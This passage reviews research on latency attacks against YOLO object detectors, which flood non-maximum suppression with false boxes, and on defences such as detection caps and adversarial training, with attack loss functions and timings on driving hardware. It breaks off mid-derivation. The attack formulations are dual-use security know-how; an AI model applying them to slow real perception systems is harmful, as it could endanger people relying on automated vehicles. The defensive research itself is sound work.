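"Phantom Sponges", by Shapira and colleagues, was the first published latency attack on a complete detection system. Its name refers to "sponge examples", inputs that make a network use more energy by activating more of its neurons. Shapira and colleagues first tried that method on YOLO itself, but it failed because nearly all of YOLO's neurons are already active on ordinary images. They then attacked non-maximum suppression (NMS) with a universal perturbation added to every frame of a video.

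They trained the pattern with a loss of three weighted terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{conf}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{area}} + \lambda_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}} .$$

- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{conf}}$ adds up $T - \hat C_i\,\hat p_i^{\,t}$ over the boxes that fail the confidence filters and divides by the number of candidate boxes. Here $T$ is the confidence threshold and $t$ is a class the attacker chooses. A box that passes the filters drops out of the sum, so the attack spends nothing on raising it further.
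- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{area}}$ is the average area of the admitted boxes. Shrinking the boxes helps them survive NMS, as in *Daedalus*, and leaves room for others.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}$ compares the final detections before and after the attack. For each original detection it takes 1 minus the highest IoU with any new one, so it is low when the detector still finds the real objects.

The attack used "car" as the class $t$. Some versions of NMS handle each class separately, so 20,000 boxes in a single class make about 200 million pairs, while the same boxes spread evenly over 80 classes make only about 2.5 million. On a newer version that handles all classes at once, choosing a class made almost no difference.

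Adding false objects makes it harder to keep the real ones. The table gives results for YOLOv5s on driving photographs. Strength is the Euclidean size of the perturbation.

| Attack | Admitted boxes | NMS time, ms | Original objects still detected, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 2.2 | 100 |
| Strength 30, with the term that keeps real objects | 9,000 | 13 | 77 |
| Strength 70, without that term | 19,200 | 37.1 | 18 |

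When the loss included $\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}$, the pattern produced false objects near the edges of the picture, over sky and road, rather than in the centre. This worked because traffic appears in similar places in most driving photographs. On PASCAL VOC, whose photographs show more varied scenes, the weaker attack admitted only 3,000 boxes and kept 72 per cent of the original objects.

Shapira and colleagues also ran the strong version on 15 driving videos. The average time per frame rose from 24.7 to 62.2 ms, and the frame rate fell from about 40 to 16 per second. NMS took 3 ms of the original time and 40.5 ms of the new one, which leaves 21.7 ms for everything else in both cases. The attack did not slow the network at all. (They call the change a 251 per cent increase, but the attacked videos took 2.5 times as long, which is an increase of about 150 per cent.)

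A pattern trained only on YOLOv5s did not transfer to YOLOv3 or YOLOv4. It left YOLOv3 with about 10 admitted boxes and YOLOv4 with about 5, fewer than on clean images. These detectors found only 10 and 5 per cent of the original objects, so on them the pattern acted as a hiding attack. A pattern trained on all three models produced between 11,800 and 14,500 admitted boxes on each, so an attacker who can narrow the target down to a few models doesn't need to know which one it is.

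*Beyond PhantomSponges* (Schoof, Koffas and colleagues, 2024) replaced the area term with the average IoU over all pairs of boxes, but kept the old term when that calculation didn't fit in memory. It reports an increase of up to 550 per cent in NMS time on YOLOv5s, which matches a rise from 0.8 to 5.2 ms. Total time per image rose only from 9.5 to 14.2 ms. The original attack had no effect at those settings. With other weights it raised NMS time on the same model to 7.5 ms, though it kept 40 per cent of the original objects instead of 54. The new term makes the attack work in more settings, but the 550 per cent does not measure the new term's advantage over the original attack's best result.

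They also found a low-compute defence, which is to rescale each image's height by a random factor before detection. With a factor between 0.8 and 0.95, their strongest example fell from 11,109 admitted boxes to 907, and NMS time returned to 1.0 ms. The detector also found 75 per cent of the original objects instead of 54. The pattern evidently depends on precise pixel alignment. An attacker could train the pattern on randomly resized images, as Eykholt and colleagues did with moving road signs, which would test the defence harder.

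### *Overload*

Chen and colleagues dropped every term except confidence. Their attack raises

$$\sum_i f(F_i),$$

where $F_i$ is the score defined earlier, which switches from confidence to objectness alone once a box passes the threshold, and $f$ is an increasing function. Nothing in the sum shrinks boxes, separates them or protects the real detections.

They tested whether the number of boxes left after NMS affects running time by attacking YOLOv5s on the Jetson and varying the IoU threshold of NMS. In the image with the median running time, a threshold of 0 left 550 boxes and took 200.0 ms. A threshold of 1, which deletes nothing, left 24,381 boxes, about 44 times as many, but took 245.4 ms, less than a quarter longer.

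Dropping the overlap term also greatly reduced the computing resources the attack needed, since tracking the IoU of every pair of boxes during optimisation took more memory than a 32-gigabyte GPU had. *Overload* processed 16 images in about three minutes, while *Daedalus* needed about 145 minutes for ten.

Plain PGD tends to pile its false boxes into a few areas and leave others empty. Chen and colleagues therefore added what they call spatial attention, which divides the image into a grid and gives each cell a weight. At each step, the attack lowers the weight of cells that already hold many boxes or have stopped gaining new ones, then scales the pixel changes in each cell by its weight. In the median image, this raised the number of admitted boxes from 22,273 to 24,000 on YOLOv5s, and from 16,755 to 22,363 on the smaller YOLOv5n.

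They recommend a 5 × 5 grid, but the evidence for that size is thin. Their appendix gives nearly identical figures for the two models, so one set is probably a copying error. A 20 × 20 grid admitted more boxes than a 5 × 5 grid in the median image, but fewer in most of the other images listed.

*Overload* ran its main test on 1,000 COCO photographs. Under attack, YOLOv5s admitted more than 20,000 boxes on over 90 per cent of the images, and YOLOv5n did so on over 60 per cent. The median time on the Jetson rose from 16.4 to 217.8 ms for YOLOv5s (about 13 times as long) and from 11.5 to 128.9 ms for YOLOv5n (about 11 times).

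An attacker can slow a detector by altering only some of the frames. When Chen and colleagues fed a stream of images to YOLOv5s, it processed 43.5 frames per second with no attacked images, 12.3 when a quarter of them were attacked, and 4.3 when all were. The slowdown was smaller on faster processors. With every image attacked, the average time per image rose from 23 to 230 ms on the Jetson, but only from 11 to 62 ms on an Nvidia 1080 Ti and from 16 to 54 ms on an A100, a data-centre GPU.

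These times are approximate. On the Jetson, one attacked image with 23,112 admitted boxes took 122 ms and another with 24,778 took 278 ms, although the quadratic formula predicts a difference of only about 15 per cent. The appendix also reports the same attack without spatial attention in two tables, with identical box counts but different times. The times are 167 and 210 ms for the median YOLOv5s image, and 34 and 59 ms for YOLOv5n. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that scheduling and the state of the processor's memory affect running time. The order of magnitude is believable, but the exact multiple would probably change in a repeat test.

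### Which boxes the attack pushes

Chen and colleagues tried four versions of $f$ without spatial attention, and two of them admitted about twice as many boxes as the others, or more.

The derivative of $f$ explains why. Suppose for simplicity that a box's class probability is 1, so that $x$ is its objectness score. The gradient with respect to the raw objectness score is $f'(x)\,x(1-x)$. The table gives this gradient for a background box with a score of 0.01 and for one that has already reached 0.9, along with the number of admitted boxes in the image with the median running time.

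| $f(x)$ | Gradient at 0.01 | Gradient at 0.9 | Second divided by first | Admitted, YOLOv5s | Admitted, YOLOv5n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\log x$ | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 22,273 | 16,755 |
| $\tanh x$ | 0.0099 | 0.044 | 4.4 | 19,677 | 16,128 |
| $-\log(1-x)$ | 0.01 | 0.9 | 90 | 10,955 | 9,631 |
| $x^2/2$ | 0.0001 | 0.081 | about 820 | 6,934 | 6,920 |

The more a function favours boxes that already score highly, the fewer boxes reach NMS, and the functions rank in the same order on both models. A box scoring 0.9 has already passed the filters, so raising its score adds no work for NMS. Chen and colleagues also conclude that $f$ should rise more and more slowly as the score grows.

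The function $-\log(1-x)$, which did considerably worse than the logarithm in Chen and colleagues' tests, is the objectness loss of a background box. Choi and Tian's attack and the later fabrication attack of Chow and colleagues both raise this loss. It is probably a poor choice for an attacker who wants as many false boxes as possible, although the comparison isn't exact because Chen and colleagues applied the function to the product of objectness and class probability.

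### The attacks on one graphics card, and outside the computer

*Phantom Sponges* and *Overload* used different hardware, so their slowdowns are hard to compare. In *Investigating Stealthy Latency Attacks Against Camera-Based Object Detection Systems*, Xia, Gao and Shi ran both attacks on an Nvidia RTX 3090, a powerful desktop GPU, at the same perturbation strength. They also included DetStorm, an attack by Muller and colleagues, and their own attack, Groundswell, which places false objects where real ones seldom appear. Times in the table are totals per image.

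| Attack | Admitted boxes, YOLOv5s | Time, YOLOv5s, ms | Original objects kept, YOLOv5s, % | Time, YOLOv8s, ms | Time, YOLOv11s, ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 101 | 15.2 | 100 | 12.8 | 15.3 |
| *Phantom Sponges*, not keeping real objects | 18,900 | 39.8 | 18 | 18.8 | 20.3 |
| *Phantom Sponges*, keeping real objects | 13,300 | 24.9 | 62.9 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| *Overload* | 15,400 | 31.0 | 4.5 | 18.3 | 20.1 |
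| DetStorm | 19,800 | 41.1 | 2.2 | 16.8 | 20.8 |
| Groundswell, most aggressive | 19,000 | 41.4 | 18.1 | 18.2 | 20.9 |
| Groundswell, most cautious | 13,000 | 24.0 | 64.3 | 14.2 | 18.7 |

The strongest attacks made YOLOv5s about 2.7 times slower, much less than the factor of 13 on the Jetson. No attack increased YOLOv8s's processing time by even 50 per cent, mainly because YOLOv8 predicts only 8,400 candidate boxes at this image size. Attacks that left most real objects visible to YOLOv5s slowed it by about 9 ms. Groundswell barely differs from *Phantom Sponges* at a similar level of concealment, and its main advantage is that it takes 80 per cent less time to train.

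Xia and colleagues take 30 ms as the limit for highly automated driving. On YOLOv5s, the aggressive attacks exceed this limit but the cautious ones don't. None of the attacks reaches it on the two newer models.

All of these figures come from altered image files, and there is less evidence for attacks that have to pass through a real camera. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a survey by Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), gives DetStorm's own results as an average of 506 per cent more detected objects and delays of up to 8.1 seconds. The longest delay is about 200 times the 41 ms that Xia and colleagues measured for the same attack, so the delay must depend heavily on the hardware and on how much of the system is timed. Xia and colleagues propose a physical version of Groundswell, but according to the survey they tested it only digitally. None of the attacks on perception systems that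 the survey compares involved a full trial on the road.

### EVADE: do the attacks work in practice?

Monteuuis and colleagues (2025), in *Latency NMS Attacks*, concluded that in their current form these attacks are "just fantasy". They built a test framework called EVADE and applied it to the four attacks with public code: *Daedalus*, *Phantom Sponges*, its 2024 extension and *Overload*. The tests, which Gu and colleagues describe in detail, covered 15 YOLO models, 7 hardware platforms, 3 datasets and 3 file formats for deploying a model, as well as models with weights rounded to 8-bit integers. Monteuuis and colleagues generated 114 sets of attacked images.

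They found that the attacks did not transfer between YOLO versions, or even between sizes of the same version, so an attacker has to know the exact model. The universal patterns of *Phantom Sponges* and its extension also stopped working on a new dataset, even when both datasets contained driving scenes. Converting a model to another file format gave no protection, and *Overload* still worked after the model was quantized to 8-bit integers.

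The failure to transfer between models confirms earlier results. Chen and colleagues had seen no transfer within the YOLOv5 family, and Shapira and colleagues had needed to train on all three of their target models. The failure to transfer between datasets is harder to reconcile with the earlier work, because the pattern that slowed the 15 driving videos had been trained on a different set of driving photographs. That pattern was the strong version, which was not trained to preserve detections of the real objects, and a weaker pattern may be more sensitive to the scene.

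The lack of transfer matters little when the target uses standard public weights. Xia and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that runs Autoware, a publicly documented driving system, with YOLOv5. Another attack cited in the survey, *Steal Now and Attack Later*, produced false objects on several detectors and on Google's commercial image service without knowledge of the models. Its evaluation included no timings on the devices that run such detectors, so it does not show that an attacker without that knowledge could slow one down.

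Monteuuis and colleagues also concluded that the delays stay within what applications can tolerate. When NMS runs on a GPU, the models can't supply enough boxes for an attack to exceed a time budget of 100 to 500 ms. By their count, YOLOv5 can pass at most about 25,000 boxes to NMS, and YOLOv8 about 8,000. When NMS runs on the CPU, attacks can push YOLOv5 to 2 seconds, while YOLOv8 stays under 500 ms. This gap is expected if NMS time grows quadratically with the number of boxes, since 8,000 boxes make only about a tenth as many pairs as 25,000.

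This disagreement is partly about deadlines. A frame time of 41 ms exceeds a 30 ms limit but is well within a 100 ms one. Gu and colleagues point out that no single deadline applies to automated driving, because the acceptable delay depends on speed, braking distance and how often the sensors update. At 30 metres a second, a vehicle travels 0.8 metres in the 26 ms that the strongest attack added on the desktop GPU, and about 6 metres in the 207 ms that *Overload* added on the Jetson.

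The Jetson result of 230 ms per frame doesn't fit EVADE's conclusion well, because it exceeds the lower end of the budget range. Gu and colleagues explain that the hardware result is partly a calculation. Monteuuis and colleagues timed NMS on each platform with artificial boxes and compared the resulting curves with the time budgets of applications, but did not time every attack on every platform. The method is reasonable, since the number of admitted boxes largely determines the running time, and Chen and colleagues had used artificial boxes in the same way. But Chen and colleagues also found that real images with nearly equal numbers of boxes could differ more than twofold in running time, so a calculated curve has a wide margin of error.

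Gu and colleagues conclude that a reported slowdown is specific to the combination of attack, model and settings tested. They add that the original papers omitted the decisive settings. This criticism is too harsh, because Shapira and colleagues gave their confidence threshold and NMS version, and Chen and colleagues gave their image size.

### What a limit on detections protects

Monteuuis and colleagues tested three different kinds of defence and report that each mitigated the attacks. They base this on the number of boxes left after NMS, which is a poor indicator of how long NMS took. This problem is clearest in their main recommendation, lowering `max_det`, which caps the number of detections the software reports. The default is 300, but the original tests of the four attacks used 30,000, which they consider unrealistic for most applications.

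The Ultralytics software processes an image in this order:

1. Discard boxes below the confidence threshold.
2. Sort the rest and keep at most 30,000, a limit called `max_nms`.
3. Run NMS on all of them.
4. Keep at most `max_det` of the survivors.

With `max_det` at 300, the four attacks left between 152 and 300 boxes in the output. With `max_det` at 10, they left 6 to 8, compared with 5 on clean images. That output looks almost normal, but the limit applies only after NMS has finished. If an attack gets 20,000 boxes admitted, NMS still has to process about 200 million pairs before the software discards nearly all the boxes. Gu and colleagues note that it is also impossible to tell from a count capped at 10 whether the attack has stopped working.

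They call `max_det` an emission cap because it limits what leaves a stage, whereas an admission cap limits what enters. An emission cap does help the next stage. A tracker, which follows objects from frame to frame, receives 10 boxes instead of thousands, although false tracks can still build up over time. *TrackFlood* (2026) shows that the tracker becomes the bottleneck when a detector has no NMS.

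The `max_nms` setting could protect NMS, but at 30,000 it never takes effect because even YOLOv5 has fewer candidate boxes than that. Lowering it to 1,000 would limit NMS to about half a million box pairs. This would not affect results on clean images, where only about 80 boxes normally reach NMS.

However, on an attacked image the software would keep only the 1,000 boxes with the highest confidence. If 1,000 false boxes score higher than every box on a real car, the detector would finish on time but miss the car, because the software would discard the car's boxes before NMS begins. Shapira and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both warned that such a limit could make the detector miss real objects.

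Limiting running time has a similar drawback. Shapira and colleagues point out that stopping NMS after a fixed time gives the attacker what they wanted, since the system gets no complete result for that frame. Chen and colleagues add that some software processes images in batches and skips the rest of a batch when one image uses up the allowed time. One attacked image can then leave several clean ones unprocessed.

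## 2019 to 2025: training detectors to resist these attacks

Limits on boxes and running time leave the network itself unchanged. An attacked image still produces thousands of high scores, and the software has to decide which boxes to throw away. Adversarial training changes the network's weights so that the scores stay low. During training, the program attacks each image before learning from it and keeps the correct labels:

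$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) \Big].$$

Here θ stands for the weights, $f_\theta$ for the detector and $y$ for the labelled objects in image $x$. The inner maximization searches for a harmful image using FGSM or PGD, and the outer minimization makes an ordinary weight update on that image. The two steps alternate for every batch, so the attack targets the current weights.

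In a training photograph of an empty road, for example, the inner search might raise the objectness score of some background boxes from 0.01 to 0.6. The photograph is still labeled as empty, so the objectness loss is now large and the weight update pushes those scores down. A background box at 0.6 counts about 60 times as much in this update as one at 0.01, so the clean photograph would have changed the weights very little.

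In adversarial training, the search for a perturbation can raise a different loss from the one that the weight update lowers, and the choice of loss determines which mistakes the network trains on. In YOLOv3, YOLOv4 and YOLOv5, for example, a search that raises the classification loss produces few false objects. Ten-step PGD needs ten extra gradient computations for each weight update, so training takes about eleven times as long, and most work on detectors uses one step instead.

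### Two attacks and a choice between them

Zhang and Wang brought adversarial training to detectors in 2019. Because SSD's classification and localization gradients often disagree, an attack on the sum of the two losses wastes part of its budget. Their algorithm therefore keeps the losses apart during the search:

1. Add random noise to the image, within the budget ε.
2. From that starting point, take one FGSM step that raises the classification loss. From the same point, take a separate step that raises the localization loss.
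3. Compute the total training loss for both images and keep the image with the higher loss.
4. Update the weights to lower the total loss on that image.

They compared this with three simpler searches, using SSD on PASCAL VOC with ε = 8. The table gives mAP at an IoU of 0.5. DAG is the 2017 attack by Xie and colleagues, which none of the models had trained on.

| Loss raised in the inner search | Clean images | Classification attack | Localization attack | DAG |
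|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Classification | 46.7 | 21.8 | 32.2 | 28.0 |
| Localization | 51.9 | 23.7 | 26.5 | 17.2 |
| Sum of the two | 38.7 | 18.3 | 27.2 | 26.4 |
| Whichever of the two hurts more | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 | 28.5 |

Choosing the more harmful attack gave the best overall result, and training on the sum gave the worst accuracy on clean images. But even the best method lowered clean mAP by 24 points, a third of the detector's accuracy, and users would see that loss on ordinary photographs even if no one attacked the system.

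Zhang and Wang hardened YOLOv3 the same way. On VOC, its mAP under DAG rose from 0.1 to 27.6. On COCO, the hardened model scored 24.0 on clean images and 21.5 under the 2018 attack on proposal networks. They did not give the clean score of an undefended YOLOv3, so the effect of hardening on its clean accuracy is unknown.

None of Zhang and Wang's attacks targeted YOLO's objectness loss, so their adversarial training gave YOLOv3 little exposure to induced false positives. It gave SSD more, because SSD's classification loss covers the background. In their example images, the attacked SSD detected a chair and a potted plant that were not there.

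### Adding the objectness loss

Choi and Tian added an attack on the objectness loss. Their method makes three attacked images, each in one step with ε = 4, using the objectness, localization and classification losses separately. It keeps the image with the highest total loss and trains on it together with the clean image, whereas Zhang and Wang trained on the attacked image alone.

They trained YOLOv4 in seven ways and tested each version with ten-step PGD on the objectness loss, also at ε = 4. The table gives mAP under this attack.

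| Loss raised in the inner search | KITTI | COCO traffic |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 28.43 | 22.17 |
| Localization | 37.86 | 33.23 |
| Classification | 39.29 | 31.71 |
| Sum of all three | 39.65 | 34.58 |
| Worse of classification and localization | 36.13 | 33.26 |
| Worst of all three | 42.26 | 34.77 |
| Objectness | 49.43 | 33.30 |

On KITTI, training on objectness attacks worked best, giving an mAP ten points higher than training on classification attacks. Training on classification attacks still raised mAP by nearly 11 points, presumably because the box, objectness and class outputs share most of the network's layers.

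Choi and Tian's main proposal, the three-way method, did seven points worse on KITTI than training on objectness attacks alone. The two methods would have been almost identical if the objectness attack had always produced the highest total loss, so the three-way method must have chosen another attack fairly often, unless the gap is an accident of training. Those choices may have hurt because the image with the highest total loss need not do the most damage to the final detections. Choi and Tian suggest instead that the classification and localization gradients conflict more on KITTI than on COCO traffic, so that training on either hurts robustness to the other. They did not report how often the method chose each attack, which would help to settle the question.

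On COCO traffic, the choice of loss to increase in the inner search made little difference. All six hardened models scored between 31.71 and 34.77, and the three-way method beat training on the summed loss by 0.19 points. Training on localization attacks did as well as training on objectness attacks. Without repeated runs, differences this small may not be meaningful, so the evidence for using objectness in the inner search comes mostly from KITTI, with three classes and about 3,700 test images.

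The abstract's improvements of "up to 21% and 12% mAP" are again differences in points, from 28.43 to 49.43 and from 22.17 to 34.77. On KITTI, the best hardened model under attack still scored 31 points below the undefended YOLOv4 on clean images. Part of that gap comes from the attack and part from the training, but the two cannot be separated because Choi and Tian reported no clean-image mAP for any hardened model. They also tested only at the ε used in training and did not count the remaining false positives.

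### *Underload*: hardening the background to meet a deadline

Wang and colleagues designed *Underload* to stop latency attacks. It uses the objectness loss for the inner search, since raising that loss changes a detector's output in much the same way as *Overload* does. Unlike Choi and Tian's method, it keeps the perturbation off the real objects and ties the training to the speed of the processor that will run the detector.

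To keep the perturbation off the objects, the program multiplies it by a mask that is 0 in a rectangle over each labelled object and 1 everywhere else. False objects appear more easily on the background, so perturbing a real car makes the car harder to learn and gives the network little useful training against false objects. On VOC, clean accuracy rose steadily as the rectangles grew, but accuracy under attack was highest when they were about 0.9 times the size of the objects.

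The link to the hardware starts from a time budget. Suppose an application allows $T$ milliseconds per frame and the network uses $T_{\text{net}}$ of them. NMS on $n$ boxes takes about $an^2 + bn$, where $a$ depends on how fast the processor compares boxes and $b$ on how fast data moves between the GPU and the CPU. The frame is on time if

$$n \le \frac{-b + \sqrt{b^2 + 4a\,(T - T_{\text{net}})}}{2a}.$$

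The formula printed in the paper omits the first $-b$ and has a minus sign under the root, which would mean that a longer deadline allows fewer boxes. If NMS takes 200 ms for 20,000 boxes and transfers take no time, $a$ is $5 \times 10^{-7}$ ms, and a detector with 18 ms to spare can handle 6,000 boxes. Comparisons took most of the time on small Jetson computers, while transfers took most of it on desktop GPUs.

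After each training round, the program counts the boxes that the model sends to NMS under attack, compares the count with this limit and changes the size of the masks. The paper's text describes masks that shrink between rounds, but its printed algorithm enlarges them, so it is unclear which version Wang and colleagues ran. In both versions the limit is based on processing time rather than correctness, so in the example above a detector that still admitted 5,000 false boxes would meet it.

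They adversarially trained a small YOLOv3, YOLOv5s and YOLOv8s with four-step PGD at ε = 1, and compared the results with the two earlier methods. They call Zhang and Wang's method MTD and Choi and Tian's OOD, for "objectness-oriented defense" (the main results table misprints it as "ODD"). Each cell below gives mAP on clean images, followed by mAP under *Overload*.

| Model and data | Undefended | MTD | OOD | *Underload* |
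|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s, VOC | 73.3 / 4.5 | 57.7 / 49.4 | 55.9 / 49.2 | 68.9 / 53.3 |
| YOLOv5s, COCO | 51.3 / 7.9 | 40.5 / 36.5 | 38.1 / 35.8 | 43.6 / 36.7 |
| YOLOv5s, BDD driving scenes | 50.7 / 4.7 | 34.0 / 24.5 | 33.8 / 25.8 | 34.6 / 26.5 |
| YOLOv8s, VOC | 82.5 / 7.7 | 68.8 / 53.0 | 68.7 / 62.4 | 72.6 / 66.5 |
| YOLOv8s, COCO | 57.7 / 20.1 | 43.6 / 40.6 | 42.2 / 39.1 | 45.7 / 42.0 |
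| YOLOv8s, BDD driving scenes | 53.4 / 5.7 | 36.1 / 34.3 | 37.1 / 34.9 | 39.3 / 36.0 |

The OOD column gives the clean-image results that Choi and Tian left out, although on other detectors and datasets. On VOC, their method lowered YOLOv5s's clean mAP by 17.4 points, while *Underload* lowered it by 4.4. Wang and colleagues' wording suggests that they implemented the version that chooses between attacks, which had done worse on KITTI than training on objectness alone.

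The advantage of *Underload* nearly disappears on BDD's driving scenes, where it lowered YOLOv5s's clean mAP by 16.1 points, almost a third, and the other two methods lowered it by about 17. This is probably because vehicles and pedestrians in BDD are small, so the mask that excludes them from the perturbation still leaves nearly the whole image perturbed, as in the older methods. The BDD results are better evidence than the VOC results of how much clean accuracy this training loses in practice, since self-driving cars are a main reason to worry about latency attacks.

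*Underload* restored the detector's speed, raising the frame rate under attack from 13 to 43 frames per second on a Jetson Orin NX. On the slower Jetson Xavier NX, with the model converted to Nvidia's TensorRT format, *Overload* raised YOLOv5s's time per image from 30.8 to 418.5 ms, while the hardened model took 31.0 ms. The same attack raised YOLOv8s's time only from 42.2 to 45.7 ms, so hardening helps that model mainly by improving its accuracy under attack.

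Hardening is not worthwhile against weak attacks. At a strength of 10, the undefended YOLOv5s scored at least 3 points higher on VOC than the hardened model. The hardened model scored higher under all three latency attacks only at strengths of 30 and above.

The main results use attacks with a strength of 70. An image perturbed at ε = 1, as in training, has a strength of at most about 4.3, so the test attacks were about 16 times stronger than any used in training. It is surprising that the protection extends so far, and one possible explanation is that the test was easier than it looks. Wang and colleagues do not say whether they made new attack images for each hardened model or reused those made for the undefended one. Latency attacks transfer poorly between models, so reused images would do little harm to a network whose weights had changed.

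### What happens when the attacker knows about the defence

A defence can look strong because the attack used to test it was badly tuned. Testing with *adaptive* attacks, in which the attacker knows how the defence works and optimises against it, guards against this. Detector defences have already failed such a test once.

In *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector*, Dong, Wei and Lin (2022) designed RobustDet to avoid losing accuracy on clean images. When they trained a hardened SSD for a few steps on attacked images, its loss rose on most clean images, and training on clean images likewise raised its loss on attacked ones. They concluded that one set of weights cannot handle both kinds of image well. RobustDet therefore has a small extra network that estimates whether an image has been attacked, and the detector mixes its filters differently depending on the result. In their tests,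 RobustDet kept nearly all of SSD's clean accuracy and resisted attacks better than MTD.

Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, repeated the test with the published code and weights. They kept ε at 8 and changed only the step size of PGD. Earlier tests had used steps as large as ε, so a single step could move a pixel from its original value to the edge of its allowed range. With 20 steps of size 2, RobustDet's mAP under the classification attack was 0.7, compared with the 41.5 reported in the original paper. The undefended SSD scored 1.3. The extra network recognised attacked images only when the changes were large, so it missed attacks made in small steps.

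The re-test also weakened the case for choosing the inner loss carefully, because MTD had lost its large 2019 advantage over training on the plain sum of the losses. Under the classification attack, SSD scored 19.6 after training with MTD and 20.7 after training on the sum. Faster R-CNN scored 18.2 with MTD and 19.0 with the sum.

That result may not carry over to YOLOv4 and YOLOv5, where only the objectness loss raises background scores directly. Re-testing YOLO models at ε = 8 with well-tuned steps would show whether the choice of loss matters there. Choi and Tian's test comes partway to such a re-test. Their attack used the loss they had trained against, and its step size was a quarter of ε, the ratio that Li and colleagues found strongest. However, it used half as many steps and half the budget.

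No one has tested *Underload* against an attack designed for it. One obvious test would perturb the real objects and the areas around them, which the mask left unperturbed in the training images. Another would run many small PGD steps on the hardened model's own objectness scores and count the boxes that pass the threshold.

Li and colleagues also found a way to harden detectors with less loss of accuracy on clean images. Earlier methods started from a backbone (the part of the network that extracts features from the image) trained on ordinary photographs, and used attacked images only during the later training for detection. Starting from a backbone already trained on attacked photographs raised the clean mAP of a hardened Faster R-CNN from 58.5 to 69.7 and its mAP under the classification attack from 19.0 to 32.2. An ordinary Faster R-CNN scored 80.4 on clean images, so the loss fell from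 about 22 points to 11. They did not test a YOLO model. The closest they tested was FCOS, another one-stage detector. At ε = 4 on COCO, the hardened FCOS scored 46.6 on clean images and 25.2 under attack, compared with 60.9 and 1.4 without hardening.

### Hardening newer YOLO models

Most of the 2026 work on hardening YOLO models defends against patches that hide objects, not against false positives. Defending against these patches reduces accuracy on clean images less. In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a small YOLO model against patches on people or on stop signs, and its clean mAP on COCO fell from 56.2 to 53.9 in both cases. A patch changes only a small part of the image, which probably explains why the loss is about 2 points rather than 10 or more.

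Researchers have also tested patch defences against attackers who adapt. Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, hardened YOLOv10 against a hiding patch, made a new patch for the hardened model, hardened the model again, and continued for five rounds. Accuracy at detecting people in images without patches fell from 0.59 to 0.58 at worst, on a scale of 0 to 1. When each model trained only on the latest patch, the patches still lowered accuracy by an average of 0.10 more than plain grey squares of the same size. Training on all earlier patches helped, but each round's new patch still lowered accuracy, and the researchers concluded that adversarial training alone is not enough. Each patch took about three and a half hours to make on a fast GPU, which limited the number of rounds.

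*ARMOR* (2026) reports better results for a YOLOv3 that finds cars in aerial video. Against patches made with knowledge of the defence, the detector found cars in the example images with an average confidence of 0.62, while detectors using the other defences found none. The test set was 63 images of one side street, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

Defences against patches that hide objects can themselves cause false positives. Bayer and colleagues warn that if too many training objects carry a patch, the detector starts to treat the patch as part of the object, so they put one on only a quarter of the people. Wu and colleagues' own defence, *AdROD*, has a similar problem. For each frame, it uses random numbers to generate ten slightly different detectors, so that an attacker cannot know in advance which weights to attack. It keeps any box that at least one of the ten reports with a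 confidence above 0.5, so a patch must fool all ten detectors to hide an object but only one to create a false object. Wu and colleagues tested only attacks on objects that exist. Running ten detectors cut the speed on a Jetson AGX Xavier from 66.9 frames per second to 5.4.

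## 2023 to 2026: detectors without a separate objectness score

Researchers developed most objectness attacks on YOLOv3, YOLOv4 and YOLOv5, which give every candidate box an objectness score. YOLOv8, released by Ultralytics in 2023, and the main YOLO versions since then do not compute this score. Attackers can still make these detectors report false objects by raising the class scores, which now also separate objects from background.

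### Which versions dropped the score

| Versions | Objectness score | What the training loss measures |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv1 to YOLOv5 (2015 to 2020) | yes | objectness, class, position |
| YOLOv6 (2022) | only in its first release | class, position |
| YOLOv7 (2022) | yes | objectness, class, position |
| YOLOv8 to YOLOv13 (2023 to 2025) | no | class, position |
| YOLO26 (2026) | no | class, position |

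The loss code that Ultralytics publishes for YOLOv8 returns one class loss and two position losses, complete-IoU loss and distribution focal loss. A copy of YOLOv10's code on Hugging Face contains the same loss. *YOLO26* (Chakrabarty, 2026), a review of public documentation, lists these three losses for every YOLO version from 8 to 13. The output stage of the YOLO26 detector has one branch for class and one for position.

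Ultralytics also distributes YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 models rebuilt with YOLOv8's output stage, under names such as YOLOv5su. These have no objectness score either, so a model's version number is not always enough to tell whether it has one.

### What the classification loss does in YOLOv8

YOLOv8 predicts one candidate box per grid cell and uses no anchors, so a 640-pixel image has 8,400 boxes instead of YOLOv5's 25,200. Each box has four coordinates and, on COCO, 80 class probabilities. A box's confidence is its highest class probability.

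During training, a box can be assigned to an object only if the centre of its grid cell lies inside the object's labelled rectangle. According to Ultralytics, the program ranks these boxes by a score that combines class and position. With the settings in a copy of the code on Hugging Face, the score is $s^{0.5}u^{6}$, where $s$ is the predicted probability of the true class and $u$ is the box's IoU with the labelled rectangle. The program assigns the ten highest-scoring boxes to the object. Position affects the score much more than class does. For example, a box with $s = 0.64$ scores 0.43 if its IoU is 0.9, but only 0.09 if its IoU is 0.7.

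The classification loss then covers every candidate box, assigned or not:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{S} \sum_{c} \ell(t_i^c, \hat p_i^c).$$

Here $t_i^c$ is the target for class $c$, and $N$ is the sum of all targets, or 1 if that sum is smaller. An assigned box has a target between 0 and 1 for its true class, and the target is higher for boxes that fit well. Its other targets are 0, and so are all 80 targets of a background box. The position losses still include only assigned boxes.

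What follows is a derivation from this loss, not an experimental result. With $v_i^c$ as the raw output for class $c$, the gradient with respect to the image is

$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \sum_c (\hat p_i^c - t_i^c)\, \nabla_x v_i^c .$$

The formula has the same form as YOLOv4's, but without the indicator that removed the background boxes. The table compares the coefficients of a background box in the two designs.

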